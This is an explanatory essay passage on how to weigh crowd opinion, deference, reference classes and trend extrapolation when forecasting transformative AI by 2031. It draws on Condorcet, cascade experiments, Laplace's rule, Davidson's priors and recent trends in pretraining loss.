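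Many of Ana's friends have no stake in the question, which may make them less biased, but people with nothing to gain from being right may not have thought about it for long. If a friend would have said "about 5%" whatever AI companies had achieved this year, because that is what people say about dramatic predictions, the answer contains almost no information about AI. It may still reflect a sound habit of doubting dramatic predictions, since most of them fail. Ana should give that habit some weight, but count it only once, however many of her friends share it.

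## How much agreement in a crowd is worth

Counting a shared habit only once, however many friends have it, seems to ignore that a crowd can be more accurate than its members. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority vote between two answers becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are independent. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%.

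But if all 101 copy the same person, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and even a little copying makes it much less reliable. Say that 20 of them copy one other voter, while the remaining 80 still decide for themselves. The majority's chance of being right drops from 98% to about 71%, which is lower than it would be with 11 independent voters. Whenever the copied voter is wrong, the wrong answer starts with 21 votes, and the other 80 voters overcome that lead only about 29% of the time.

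### The effective number of opinions

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the median of 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair was within 1% of the correct figure. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains that individual errors cancel out when they are independent and spread evenly around the right answer. Adding more people doesn't cancel an error that everyone shares.

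Suppose n people each estimate a date, their errors have mean zero and variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The variance of the sum of their errors has n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n-1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the error in their average, σ²(1+(n-1)r)/n. The average of k independent estimates of the same quality would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two variances equal gives k = n/(1+(n-1)r), the crowd's effective number of opinions.

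If the correlation r between people's errors is 0.5, two people are worth 1.33 independent ones, ten are worth 1.82 and fifty are worth 1.96. No crowd of any size is worth more than two independent people at that correlation. In general, the limit is 1/r. Even if r is only 0.1, fifty people are worth about 8.5 and a million are worth about 10. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived similar bounds for normally distributed errors and found them "remarkably low".

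The limit exists because a correlation of 0.5 means that half of each person's error variance comes from something they all share, such as a report they have all read. Averaging removes only the other half. If you combine the average of the fifty with a forecast from someone who is as accurate as each of them but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, that forecast should therefore get about a third of the total weight, not one part in 51.

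A group can't detect this problem from how much its members differ. If each person's estimate typically misses by ten years and r is 0.5, the estimates will typically differ from their average by about seven years. Someone who assumed the fifty estimates were independent would divide that seven by the square root of 50 and conclude that the average was accurate to within about a year. Its typical error is about seven years, because the shared part of the error shifts every estimate by the same amount and so doesn't add to the differences between them.

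Agreement among forecasters doesn't prove that their errors are correlated. Fifty people with good watches will all give nearly the same time, even if the small errors in their watches are unrelated. Nobody can measure r, the correlation between errors, for a forecast about 2031, so people have to estimate it from similar questions that already have answers or, more often, from where the forecasters got their views.

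### Following the people who spoke first

People who start with separate evidence and reason perfectly can still end up making dependent errors. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows this with a model of people who decide one after another whether to adopt a behaviour. The model applies just as well to people who take turns saying whether transformative AI will come soon or late.

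Suppose people answer a question one at a time, and its two possible answers are equally likely before anyone has evidence. Each person gets a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time. They hear the earlier answers but not the reasons for them, then give the answer that seems more likely, tossing a coin if the two seem equally likely.

Carla speaks first. She has only her own evidence, so she follows it and says "soon". Dev can tell from this what her evidence was. If his points the same way, he says "soon", and if it points to "late", the two pieces cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says "soon" and Esra, who speaks next, has evidence that points to "late". She knows that Carla's evidence favoured "soon" and that Dev's probably did. Together, their answers make "soon" about 1.7 times as likely as "late", while her own evidence favours "late" by a factor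 of only 1.5. That leaves her at 53% for "soon", so she says "soon".

She would also have said "soon" if her evidence had pointed that way, so nobody can learn anything about her evidence from her answer. Femi, who speaks after her, is therefore in the same position and says "soon" whatever his evidence, and so does everyone after him. Bikhchandani and his co-authors call this an informational cascade.

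Even if a thousand people now say "soon" in turn, an outsider who understands how they got there should be only 63% confident that they are right, because 37% of cascades are wrong with evidence of this quality. Condorcet's 101 voters were individually no better than these people, but their majority was wrong only about 2% of the time. Cascades also tend to start early. In this example, there is a 76% chance that one has begun after two people have spoken, and the chance that none has begun after ten is below one in a thousand.

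Everyone in the queue has acted reasonably, but they pass on their conclusions without their evidence. If each of them had said what they had seen, later speakers could have combined the evidence, and the group would almost certainly have ended up with the right answer. In this simple model, sharing exact credences would have been enough. Dev would have said 69% if his evidence agreed with Carla's and 50% if it didn't, so everyone could have worked out what he had seen. This is a good reason to ask people for a number instead of asking whether they have "short timelines".

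A cascade is also fragile because it rests on little evidence. If a latecomer has slightly better evidence than the others, right 70% of the time, and it points to "late", they should say "late" even if the thousand people before them said otherwise. Group opinion can therefore swing suddenly on little new evidence.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, the other with two dark and one light, and rolled a die to choose between them. Each student in turn looked privately at one ball from the chosen urn, then guessed aloud which urn it was. The experimenters paid for correct guesses, so students had little reason to follow the others unless they thought the others were right. Cascades formed in about seven in ten of the rounds where they were possible, and some settled on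 the wrong urn because the first few balls were misleading.

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran a further experiment to test whether people follow others for the reason the theory gives. They found little evidence that people do, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better. If people usually behave this way, real crowds are somewhat more informative than the model implies, because people who follow their own signal keep adding their evidence after a perfect reasoner would have stopped.

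### Revising after seeing other people's answers

In most conversations, people hear each other's opinions and revise their own several times. To study this, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 participants factual questions, such as how long Switzerland's border is, and had them answer each one five times (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*). Between rounds, some participants saw the group's average, some saw every individual answer, and some saw neither.

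The answers of people who saw others' answers became more similar, but the group did not become more accurate. As the answers converged, the truth was more likely to lie near the edge of their range or outside it. People also became more confident. To anyone who consults the group afterwards, the answers therefore look more trustworthy than before, even though their range is less likely to contain the truth.

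*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which people answered more accurately after seeing others' arguments, or statistics about others' answers, than after getting no feedback. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker and colleagues (2017) found that the effect depends on whose answers each person can see. Influence reliably made the group's estimate more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts, even as people's answers became more alike. The group's estimate was more likely to get worse if one central person dominated.

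The improvement came from the people with the worst first guesses, who tended to change their minds the most. For example, three people might guess 310, 400 and 520 calories for a meal that contains 300. Their average is 410. If the person at 310 is confident and doesn't move while the others move halfway to the average, the new average is about 393. But if the others can see only the guess of 520 and move halfway to it, the average rises to 465. When a group has one central person, its accuracy depends heavily on how good that person's guess is.

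Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to see why such studies conflict. They concluded that the effect of network structure depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. All these experiments used questions with known answers. People who know roughly how many calories are in a meal have reason to be confident, and their stubbornness helps the group. It is far from clear that the most stubborn AI forecasters are also the most accurate.

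### Counting the same opinion twice

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that most people who quote a timeline have never worked one out themselves. If so, people are treating each other's views as independent when nearly all those views come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke worried that this would make people overconfident and lead circles of friends to converge on a date without good reason.

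A reader who replied to the post remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. When asked why, they said smart people they trusted were saying so. Some of those trusted people had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. But their opinions together were worth little more than one, and they would have agreed just as much if he had been wrong.

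Suppose Greta's independent impression is that an event is 70% likely. Three friends each have an independent impression of 30%, but after hearing hers they split the difference and tell people "50%". A newcomer who asks all four hears 70%, 50%, 50% and 50%, and averages them to 55%, whereas the average of the four independent impressions is 40%. Greta's opinion gets five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter, even though everyone answered honestly and did the sums correctly.

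The problem is worse if people treat each report as new evidence. Someone starts at 50%, finds evidence that favours an event by 3 to 1, and moves to 75%. A friend with no evidence adopts the 75% and later repeats it. If the first person has forgotten where the friend got the figure, they may count it as another 3 to 1 and move to 9 to 1, or 90%. Counting it a third time takes them to 96%, though neither person has found any evidence since the first piece.

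*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss risks from AI. Respondents named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Next were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named at least twice as often as anyone ranked below these four. Clarke put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions.

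The survey doesn't show how much weight people gave to each name, and anyone could take part, so the respondents may not be typical. The many who named themselves are also hard to interpret, because it sounds better to have your own view and the line between checking an argument and trusting the person who made it is vague. One respondent suspected afterwards that they had claimed an "inside view" when they had mostly picked up their beliefs from the people around them. Another of Clarke's readers thought that people often believe a technical argument has persuaded them when they couldn't assess it and were really trusting its author.

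Tracing opinions back to their sources recovers some of the accuracy lost to double counting. Suppose you ask twelve friends when they expect AI to reach some milestone. Six took their date from one published forecast, three took theirs from another, and the other three each worked it out alone. If all five sources are equally good and independent of each other, the average of the twelve answers is only as accurate as the average of three independent opinions, while averaging the five sources, each counted once, gives the accuracy of five.

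That is possible only if people say where their figures come from, as Clarke recommends. Some forecasters now try to do this. One commenter on *Broad timelines*, a 2026 forum post, says they usually give probabilities close to the view they would hold without deferring, to avoid setting off a cascade of deference. They add that this view is hard to separate from deference, because it grew out of conversations with a wide range of people.

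### Why the people nearby are not a random sample

Even people who never influence each other can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, if a shared view brought them together. People choose cities, jobs and friends partly by outlook. The reader of Clarke's post who described misplaced trust in technical arguments also gave an example from philosophy. In a survey of philosophers, 70% of those who specialise in religion accepted or leaned toward theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. The specialists know the arguments best, but people who don't believe in God seldom choose to spend a career studying them.

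Suppose 30% of the people who look carefully at AI conclude that transformative AI will come soon. Of those, 80% go on to work or socialise in AI circles, compared with 10% of the people who reach the opposite conclusion. Within AI circles, 77% will then expect transformative AI soon. This sorting multiplies the odds by eight, so anyone who knew that figure could divide the odds by eight and get back to 30%. In practice nobody knows it, and it probably differs a good deal from one circle to another.

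Specialists in a subject may differ from everyone else because they have learned something, or because their opinions were unusual before they studied it. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed moving toward a group's opinion if its members started with ordinary opinions and came to hold an unusual one through study, and back toward everyone else's if the group's opinion was unusual from the beginning.

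Trammell illustrates this with a population in which half are sceptics who start with a credence of 1/3 and half are enthusiasts who start at 1/2. Everyone knows that one woman has done some research, which had a 10% chance of justifying a rise of 1/6 in anyone's credence, a 10% chance of justifying an equal fall, and an 80% chance of being uninformative. She now reports a credence of 1/2. Strangers can't tell whether she is a sceptic whose research justified a rise or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so they raise their own credences by only 1/54, or less than two percentage points. A friend who knows she started as a sceptic can infer that her research justified a rise, and should move by the full 1/6, nine times as far as a stranger. A friend who knows she started as an enthusiast can infer that she found nothing, and shouldn't move.

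Someone who has watched a group for years can reasonably end up closer to its view than outsiders do, because they know how the group reached it. They don't have to claim that they reason better than outsiders. Effective altruism is a movement of people trying to do the most good they can. Trammell, who writes about the movement, thinks its members' low estimates of the chance that climate change will destroy humanity came from studying the matter.

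When outsiders know that a group has thought hard about a question and still don't adopt its view, their disagreement is also evidence, so the common defence that they "haven't engaged with the arguments" is not enough. Sikh scholars presumably know the arguments for Sikhism best, yet most other people see no reason to defer to them. Trammell advises people to be more suspicious of themselves if they side with their own group on most controversial questions, though a group that is good at finding things out could be right about many of them.

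One reader objected that a track record can support unusual starting points. In this reader's view, effective altruists were temperamentally more open than others to possibilities that sounded like science fiction, and more and more of these had come true over the past decade. That seems to be a reason to trust the temperament. Trammell replied that everyone else can see the same record, so an effective altruist who gives it more weight than outsiders do needs information that the outsiders lack.

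The objection has some force, because a prior that has made better predictions than its rivals deserves more weight than before. But the group's failed predictions have to be counted too. A group that is open to twenty strange possibilities will be early on several of them even without any particular insight, and people remember the ones that happened. The record also belongs only to those who were in the group when it made the predictions, not to people who joined once they had begun to come true.

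Trammell's test applies equally to sceptics. If Ana's friends at the hospital once expected software to change their work quickly and gave up that belief after watching several systems fail, they have learned something she could use.

### What silence tells you

People often say nothing about AI, and their calm is an unreliable sign of what they think. Bibb Latané and John Darley showed how misleading calm can be in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room and then let smoke in through a small vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke within six minutes. When a student sat with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore the smoke, only one in ten reported it.

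In eight other groups, all three people were ordinary participants. If each had behaved as the solitary students did, someone would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups, but someone did so in only three of the eight. Afterwards, students who had kept quiet explained the smoke as steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning. Each had checked whether the others were alarmed and seen two people trying to look calm.

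The figures give a rough idea of how strong silence is as evidence. Assume that 90% of the time, none of three people would report harmless steam, whether they were apart or together. Three students in separate rooms would all ignore real smoke less than 2% of the time, so if all three see the smoke and none reports it, their silence favours steam over fire by a factor of almost 60. If they sit together, the factor is only about 1.4. Eight groups are too few to make these numbers precise, but the difference is very large.

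In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI. He argued that a fire alarm not only warns people of a possible fire but also makes that possibility common knowledge, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He predicted that no event would do the same for AGI, and that people would keep taking reassurance from each other's calm until very late.

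The experiment shows that Ana shouldn't read much into the fact that none of her friends has changed their plans because of AI. But the experiment isn't evidence that she should change hers, and her friends' calm is only weak evidence of that, so she still needs to look into AI itself.

People can hide doubt as well as alarm. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, has described feeling what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own views was that they would have been very different in another social environment. If some of Ben's colleagues privately share his doubts, each of them may see only people who seem convinced. Ben would learn more about what they believe from an anonymous poll than from a year of conversations over lunch.

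### Finding a minority that knows more

A poll that asks only for people's opinions will still favour the majority. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy found a way to spot a better-informed minority in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They asked people to give their own answer and predict how others would answer, then chose the answer that was "surprisingly popular", meaning more common than people had predicted.

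One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because that city is large and famous. Suppose 60% say yes and 40% say no. Those who say yes don't realize they are making a common mistake, so they predict that 90% of people will agree with them. Those who say no know about Harrisburg but also know that many people don't, so they predict that 70% will say yes. On average, the crowd predicts 82% yes and 18% no. The correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular because 40% of people chose it, well above the predicted 18%.

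Under certain assumptions, the method works because nobody is sure which answer is right. When people predict the vote for an answer, their predictions fall between the share it would get if it were true and the smaller share it would get if it were false, so on average they underestimate the vote for the correct answer. Across several hundred questions, on subjects including state capitals, art prices and skin lesion diagnosis, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

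The "surprisingly popular" test, which favours the answer that more people give than the crowd predicted, is less reliable on a question like the date of transformative AI. The theory behind it assumes that people base their answers on evidence, but a close-knit minority's answer can pass without any. If 5% of a town belongs to a sect and everyone else guesses 1%, the sect's doctrine passes the test. People with very short timelines could pass merely because others underestimate how many of them there are, and so could sceptics inside an AI company. A surprising result is a reason to ask the minority's members what they know, and then whether they learned it or always believed it.

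### What the group loses when everyone defers

Deference makes independent opinions harder to count, and it also leaves fewer of them. If the fifty forecasters who each typically miss by ten years had independent errors and all reported their own impressions, their average would typically miss by about 1.4 years. Suppose instead that only five formed their own impressions and the other 45 adopted the average of those five. Each of the 45 would be making a sensible choice, because their typical error would fall from 10 years to 4.5. But the average of the whole group would then typically miss by 4.5 years too, more than three times as much as if everyone had reported their own impressions.

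Everyone can get the 1.4 years if they all state their impressions before hearing the others and only then adopt the average. Friends who talk about AI over dinner almost never follow this order, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did, by having participants forecast alone before they joined a team.

*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a post from March 2026, describes and rejects a kind of modesty that leads people to give up on forming their own impression. Its author had reasoned that people like Cotra and Kokotajlo were smarter and had spent thousands more hours on the subject, and had half-jokingly considered rolling a die to decide whose timeline to adopt. Prediction markets and surveys are useful only to the extent that their participants think independently. If everyone rolled the die, their answers would repeat the published forecasts without adding any information.

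Most people's own impressions are rougher than published forecasts. If someone's errors are typically three times as large as a forecaster's, their impression is worth only a ninth of an independent forecast. But if fifty forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a fifty-first whose errors are equally correlated with theirs adds less than a thousandth of an independent forecast. The rougher impression is then worth over a hundred times as much, provided its errors are independent of the group's. Someone who has read the same five reports as everyone else can't assume that they are.

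## The outside view and the choice of reference class

Ana could look up how often similar things have happened before, which would give her an estimate that doesn't come from the same five reports as everyone else's. Forecasters call this the outside view. They set aside the details of a case and predict it from the record of similar cases, called the reference class. Ana's friends probably think they are already taking the outside view when they tell her that dramatic predictions seldom come true.

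The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of the outside view from one of his own projects. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long they would need to finish a draft. All the answers were between 18 and 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum specialist how other teams had fared from a similar stage. The specialist said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. The specialist also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, yet had just written down much the same estimate as everyone else. The team finished eight years later.

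Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) to distinguish two ways of forecasting. People who take the inside view think about the plan and its obstacles and imagine how the work will go, while those who take the outside view rely on the statistics of the reference class. The specialist had known those statistics all along but hadn't thought to apply them to a project that felt like a special case.

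### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar ones ran late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of only 49 days.

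Professional planners also underestimate costs. In a 2002 study of 258 large transport projects, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten had cost more than planned, with an average overrun of 45% for railways and 20% for roads. A planner who adds 45% to a new railway's budget without knowing anything about the route is taking the outside view. Flyvbjerg suspects that many promoters deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved, so the adjustment would correct for self-interest as well as honest optimism.

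There is also some evidence that the method helps people forecast world events. In the forecasting tournaments that produced the first superforecasters, volunteers who took less than an hour of training forecast about 6% to 11% more accurately than untrained volunteers. The training covered several topics besides comparison classes, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to them.

The planning fallacy is a weaker argument against short AI timelines than it looks. Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not how long other people's will. An engineer who predicts when her company will automate its research is forecasting her own project, so she should probably add some time to her estimate. Ana doesn't work at an AI company, so that correction doesn't obviously apply to her.

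### Other arguments under the same name

Kokotajlo complains in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people now use the term for almost any argument that sounds cautious. Two years earlier, after studying the research on superforecasters, he had urged people to take the outside view far more often. He lists what he has heard people call the outside view: counting similar cases, extending a trend, deferring to a survey or a market, adjusting an estimate for a suspected bias, and remarking that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class.

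Kokotajlo objects to the shared label rather than to the methods themselves, because it gives all of them an authority that only reference-class forecasting has earned. The data on theses and railways don't show that distrusting strange conclusions makes forecasts more accurate. That habit may well be sound, but to turn it into an outside view, Ana's friends would have to collect predictions that seemed equally strange at the time and count how many came true.

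Deferring to a crowd differs from taking the outside view, because the crowd may also have ignored past cases, as everyone on Kahneman's team did. An analogy is a looser kind of reference class, often with only one member. "AI is like electricity" and "AI is like the arrival of a more intelligent species" are analogies, and people on each side tend to call their own the outside view.

Correcting for bias by feel can also go wrong. Someone might tell Ana to add five years to her forecast because the AI field attracts people with short timelines. But the five years is only a guess, and nobody has asked whether her friends are biased in the other direction.

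One person told Kokotajlo that forecasters have to use the outside view because nobody has ever seen artificial general intelligence take off. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view works best when there are many past cases. He is right about that, but a lack of similar cases hurts the inside view as well, because nobody has been able to learn from experience which detailed arguments about such an event are reliable.

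A critical review of the post argued that people also misuse the word "truth", which is no reason to stop using it. Another reader still found it useful to separate arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms, as long as nobody assumes either kind is better. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice, to ask people exactly what they mean, "very sensible". When a friend says "on the outside view", Ana can easily follow this advice by asking which cases the friend has in mind and how many there are.

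### What different classes imply for AI

The most familiar reference class is failed predictions about AI. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought ten researchers could make significant progress in one summer. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the prediction was made.

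This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weaker evidence about when AI will succeed. Until an event happens, every predicted date that has passed was wrong. At the start of 1903, anyone who checked the record of predictions about powered flight would have found only failures, and the Wright brothers flew that December.

Another class is general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how long electricity took to change factories. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but at the end of the century electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They passed half only in the 1920s, when productivity also rose sharply. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine and kept everything else. The large gains came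 after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. If AI spreads like this, its full effects could take decades even if it is already good enough to produce them.

Economic history supports opposite forecasts depending on how far back one looks. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived, which suggests that AI won't change the rate much either. But in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson looked at all of human history and estimated that the world economy doubled about every 225,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years or less under industry. He concluded that if another such change is coming, the economy could be doubling every two weeks or less within a century. There have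 been only two such changes, however, and one of Kokotajlo's readers thought that calling this an outside view overstated its strength.

Forecasters can also extend recent trends in what AI can do. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, timed by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's post *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons used to double about every seven months and have doubled about every three and a half months with recent models. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working year requires about eight doublings, which would take four years and eight months at the old rate and two years and four months at the new one.

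These classes are partly about different things. Time horizons are about ability, and the history of electricity is about how quickly an ability changes society. Ana could accept everything David wrote about factories and keep her 80% for ability, but she would have to justify a figure as high as 75% for social change. Her friend at the hospital can't use the slow spread of electricity to show that AI won't soon be able to do most jobs.

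### Seventy years without success

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed how to get a probability from a record that contains no successes. His method assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If each year counts as a trial, then after n years without a success, the probability of success in the next year is 1/(n+2).

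AI researchers have been trying to match human intelligence since 1956, and 70 years without success puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/72. The chance of failing ten years in a row is 71/72 × 72/73 × ... × 80/81, which cancels to 71/81. The chance of at least one success in those ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. Over the five years to the end of 2031, it is 5/76, or 6.6%, which is close to what Ana's friends believe.

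Laplace's rule clearly overestimates the chance of early success here. In 1956 it would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Its forecast also depends on when the count begins. Counting from 1837, when Charles Babbage described a general-purpose mechanical computer, gives a 5% chance for the next ten years, while counting from 2012, when the neural networks behind today's AI began to overtake other methods, gives 40%.

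In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to repair the method. He asked what probability someone should give to AGI if they knew when research began and how much had been done, but nothing about how close AGI seemed. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Davidson replaced the even chance in the first year with a much lower one, with a central estimate of about 1 in 300. He based it on several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures that someone eventually settled. If the first year's chance is 1/F, the chance after n failures is 1/(F+n) in the simplest version of his method. Laplace's rule is the case where F is 2.

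| Research began in | Chance in the next ten years, Laplace's rule | Same, with 1 in 300 for the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1837 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 1956 | 12% | 2.6% |
| 2012 | 40% | 3.1% |

With the lower first-year chance, the start date hardly matters. Starting at 1 in 300 has the same effect as adding 298 failures to Laplace's count before research begins, so another 14 or 189 failures make little difference. But the forecaster has to justify the 1 in 300, which comes from another choice of reference class. If the first-year chance is 1 in 100 instead, the 2.6% for a 1956 start becomes 5.6%.

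The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson also counted trials by the amount of research and by the computing power used to train AI, both of which have grown very fast. When there are many trials, Laplace's rule gives a chance of success close to the number of future trials divided by the number of all trials, past and future. Suppose the total amount of AI research has doubled ten times since 1956 and will double four more times in the next ten years. If each 1% increase in the total counts as a trial, every doubling contains the same number of trials, and the chance of success in those ten years is about 4/14, or 29%, compared with 12% when counting years. Someone who expects spending on AI to stall should count fewer future trials, which lowers the estimate.

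After weighing such variations, Davidson arrived at a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out what AI systems could already do and presented the result as a starting point. After METR reported on the speed of research at Anthropic, Davidson (2026) updated strongly toward shorter timelines in *Updates from METR report*, because AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster.

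### The sceptics' best use of the past

The electricity comparison is most persuasive when made by people who accept that AI is improving quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by whether someone takes AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. They think too few people do both. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society.

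Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. The usual reply is that AI may find new drugs sooner but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply but think most people stop there instead of asking whether testing could become faster. The speeds in a reference class can change. Before 2020, the fastest vaccine to reach the public, for mumps, had taken four years to develop, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took less than one.

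They also doubt that AI will soon do research unaided. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, because AI can save researchers a lot of time without being able to choose a good problem or notice that a result is uninteresting.

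Davidson thinks the speed-up rules out one strong form of the bottleneck argument, that a shortage of computing power for experiments stops extra research labour from achieving much. The shortage could still slow research later, which he had always found more plausible. Neither point has much bearing on hospitals, courts or building permits, where Ana's friends have most of their experience.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, asks how much a responsible sceptic can still claim. Such a sceptic accepts what AI can already do and doesn't rule out machines matching human abilities, but can still doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become superintelligent and transform the world soon after that. Williams is broadly sympathetic to these doubts, but he knows of no knockdown argument for them and thinks the best arguments concern only the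 speed and scale of change. They may show that change will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect, but not that its direction will be different.

Agreement about direction matters a great deal for government policy, but a forecast about the end of 2031 depends almost entirely on speed. A sceptic could therefore accept everything Williams argues for and still give a probability of 5%.

Williams is doubtful partly because "crazy things rarely happen", so people should start out sceptical of the largest and fastest change in history. This is the distrust of strange conclusions from Kokotajlo's list. It becomes a reference class if one counts changes as large as farming and industry, of which there have been two in about 12,000 years. That gives a chance of less than one in a thousand for a typical five-year period. But the last five years were not typical, because very few such periods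 since the invention of farming included a worldwide effort to automate human thought, let alone one that had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A base rate from all of history is a fair starting point, but evidence of this sort should move people away from it quickly.

### A trend that changed speed

People who expect rapid progress often extend a trend, and this can mislead them just as badly. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a piece of text, and the loss is the average of -log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual continuation. A lower loss means better prediction.

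In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed for METR the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since then. Anyone who extended the earlier trend at the end of 2025 would have expected a fall of 0.156 to take about seven years, but at the new rate it takes one.

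The flat stretch was misleading as well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though almost three years separated them and AI improved enormously in that time. Most of OpenAI's gains came from training after pretraining, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage at all. A sceptic watching only the loss would have concluded in 2025 that progress had nearly stopped.

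Extending the new, steeper line could also be a mistake. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the bend: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it benefited from two years of accumulated research at once and had spare computing power for pretraining. If that is right, the loss will fall more slowly again once OpenAI has caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend might be a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts.

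Later figures make the bend look less dramatic. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the line. Two indexes that combine many capability tests show no matching break in early 2026. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster this year, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

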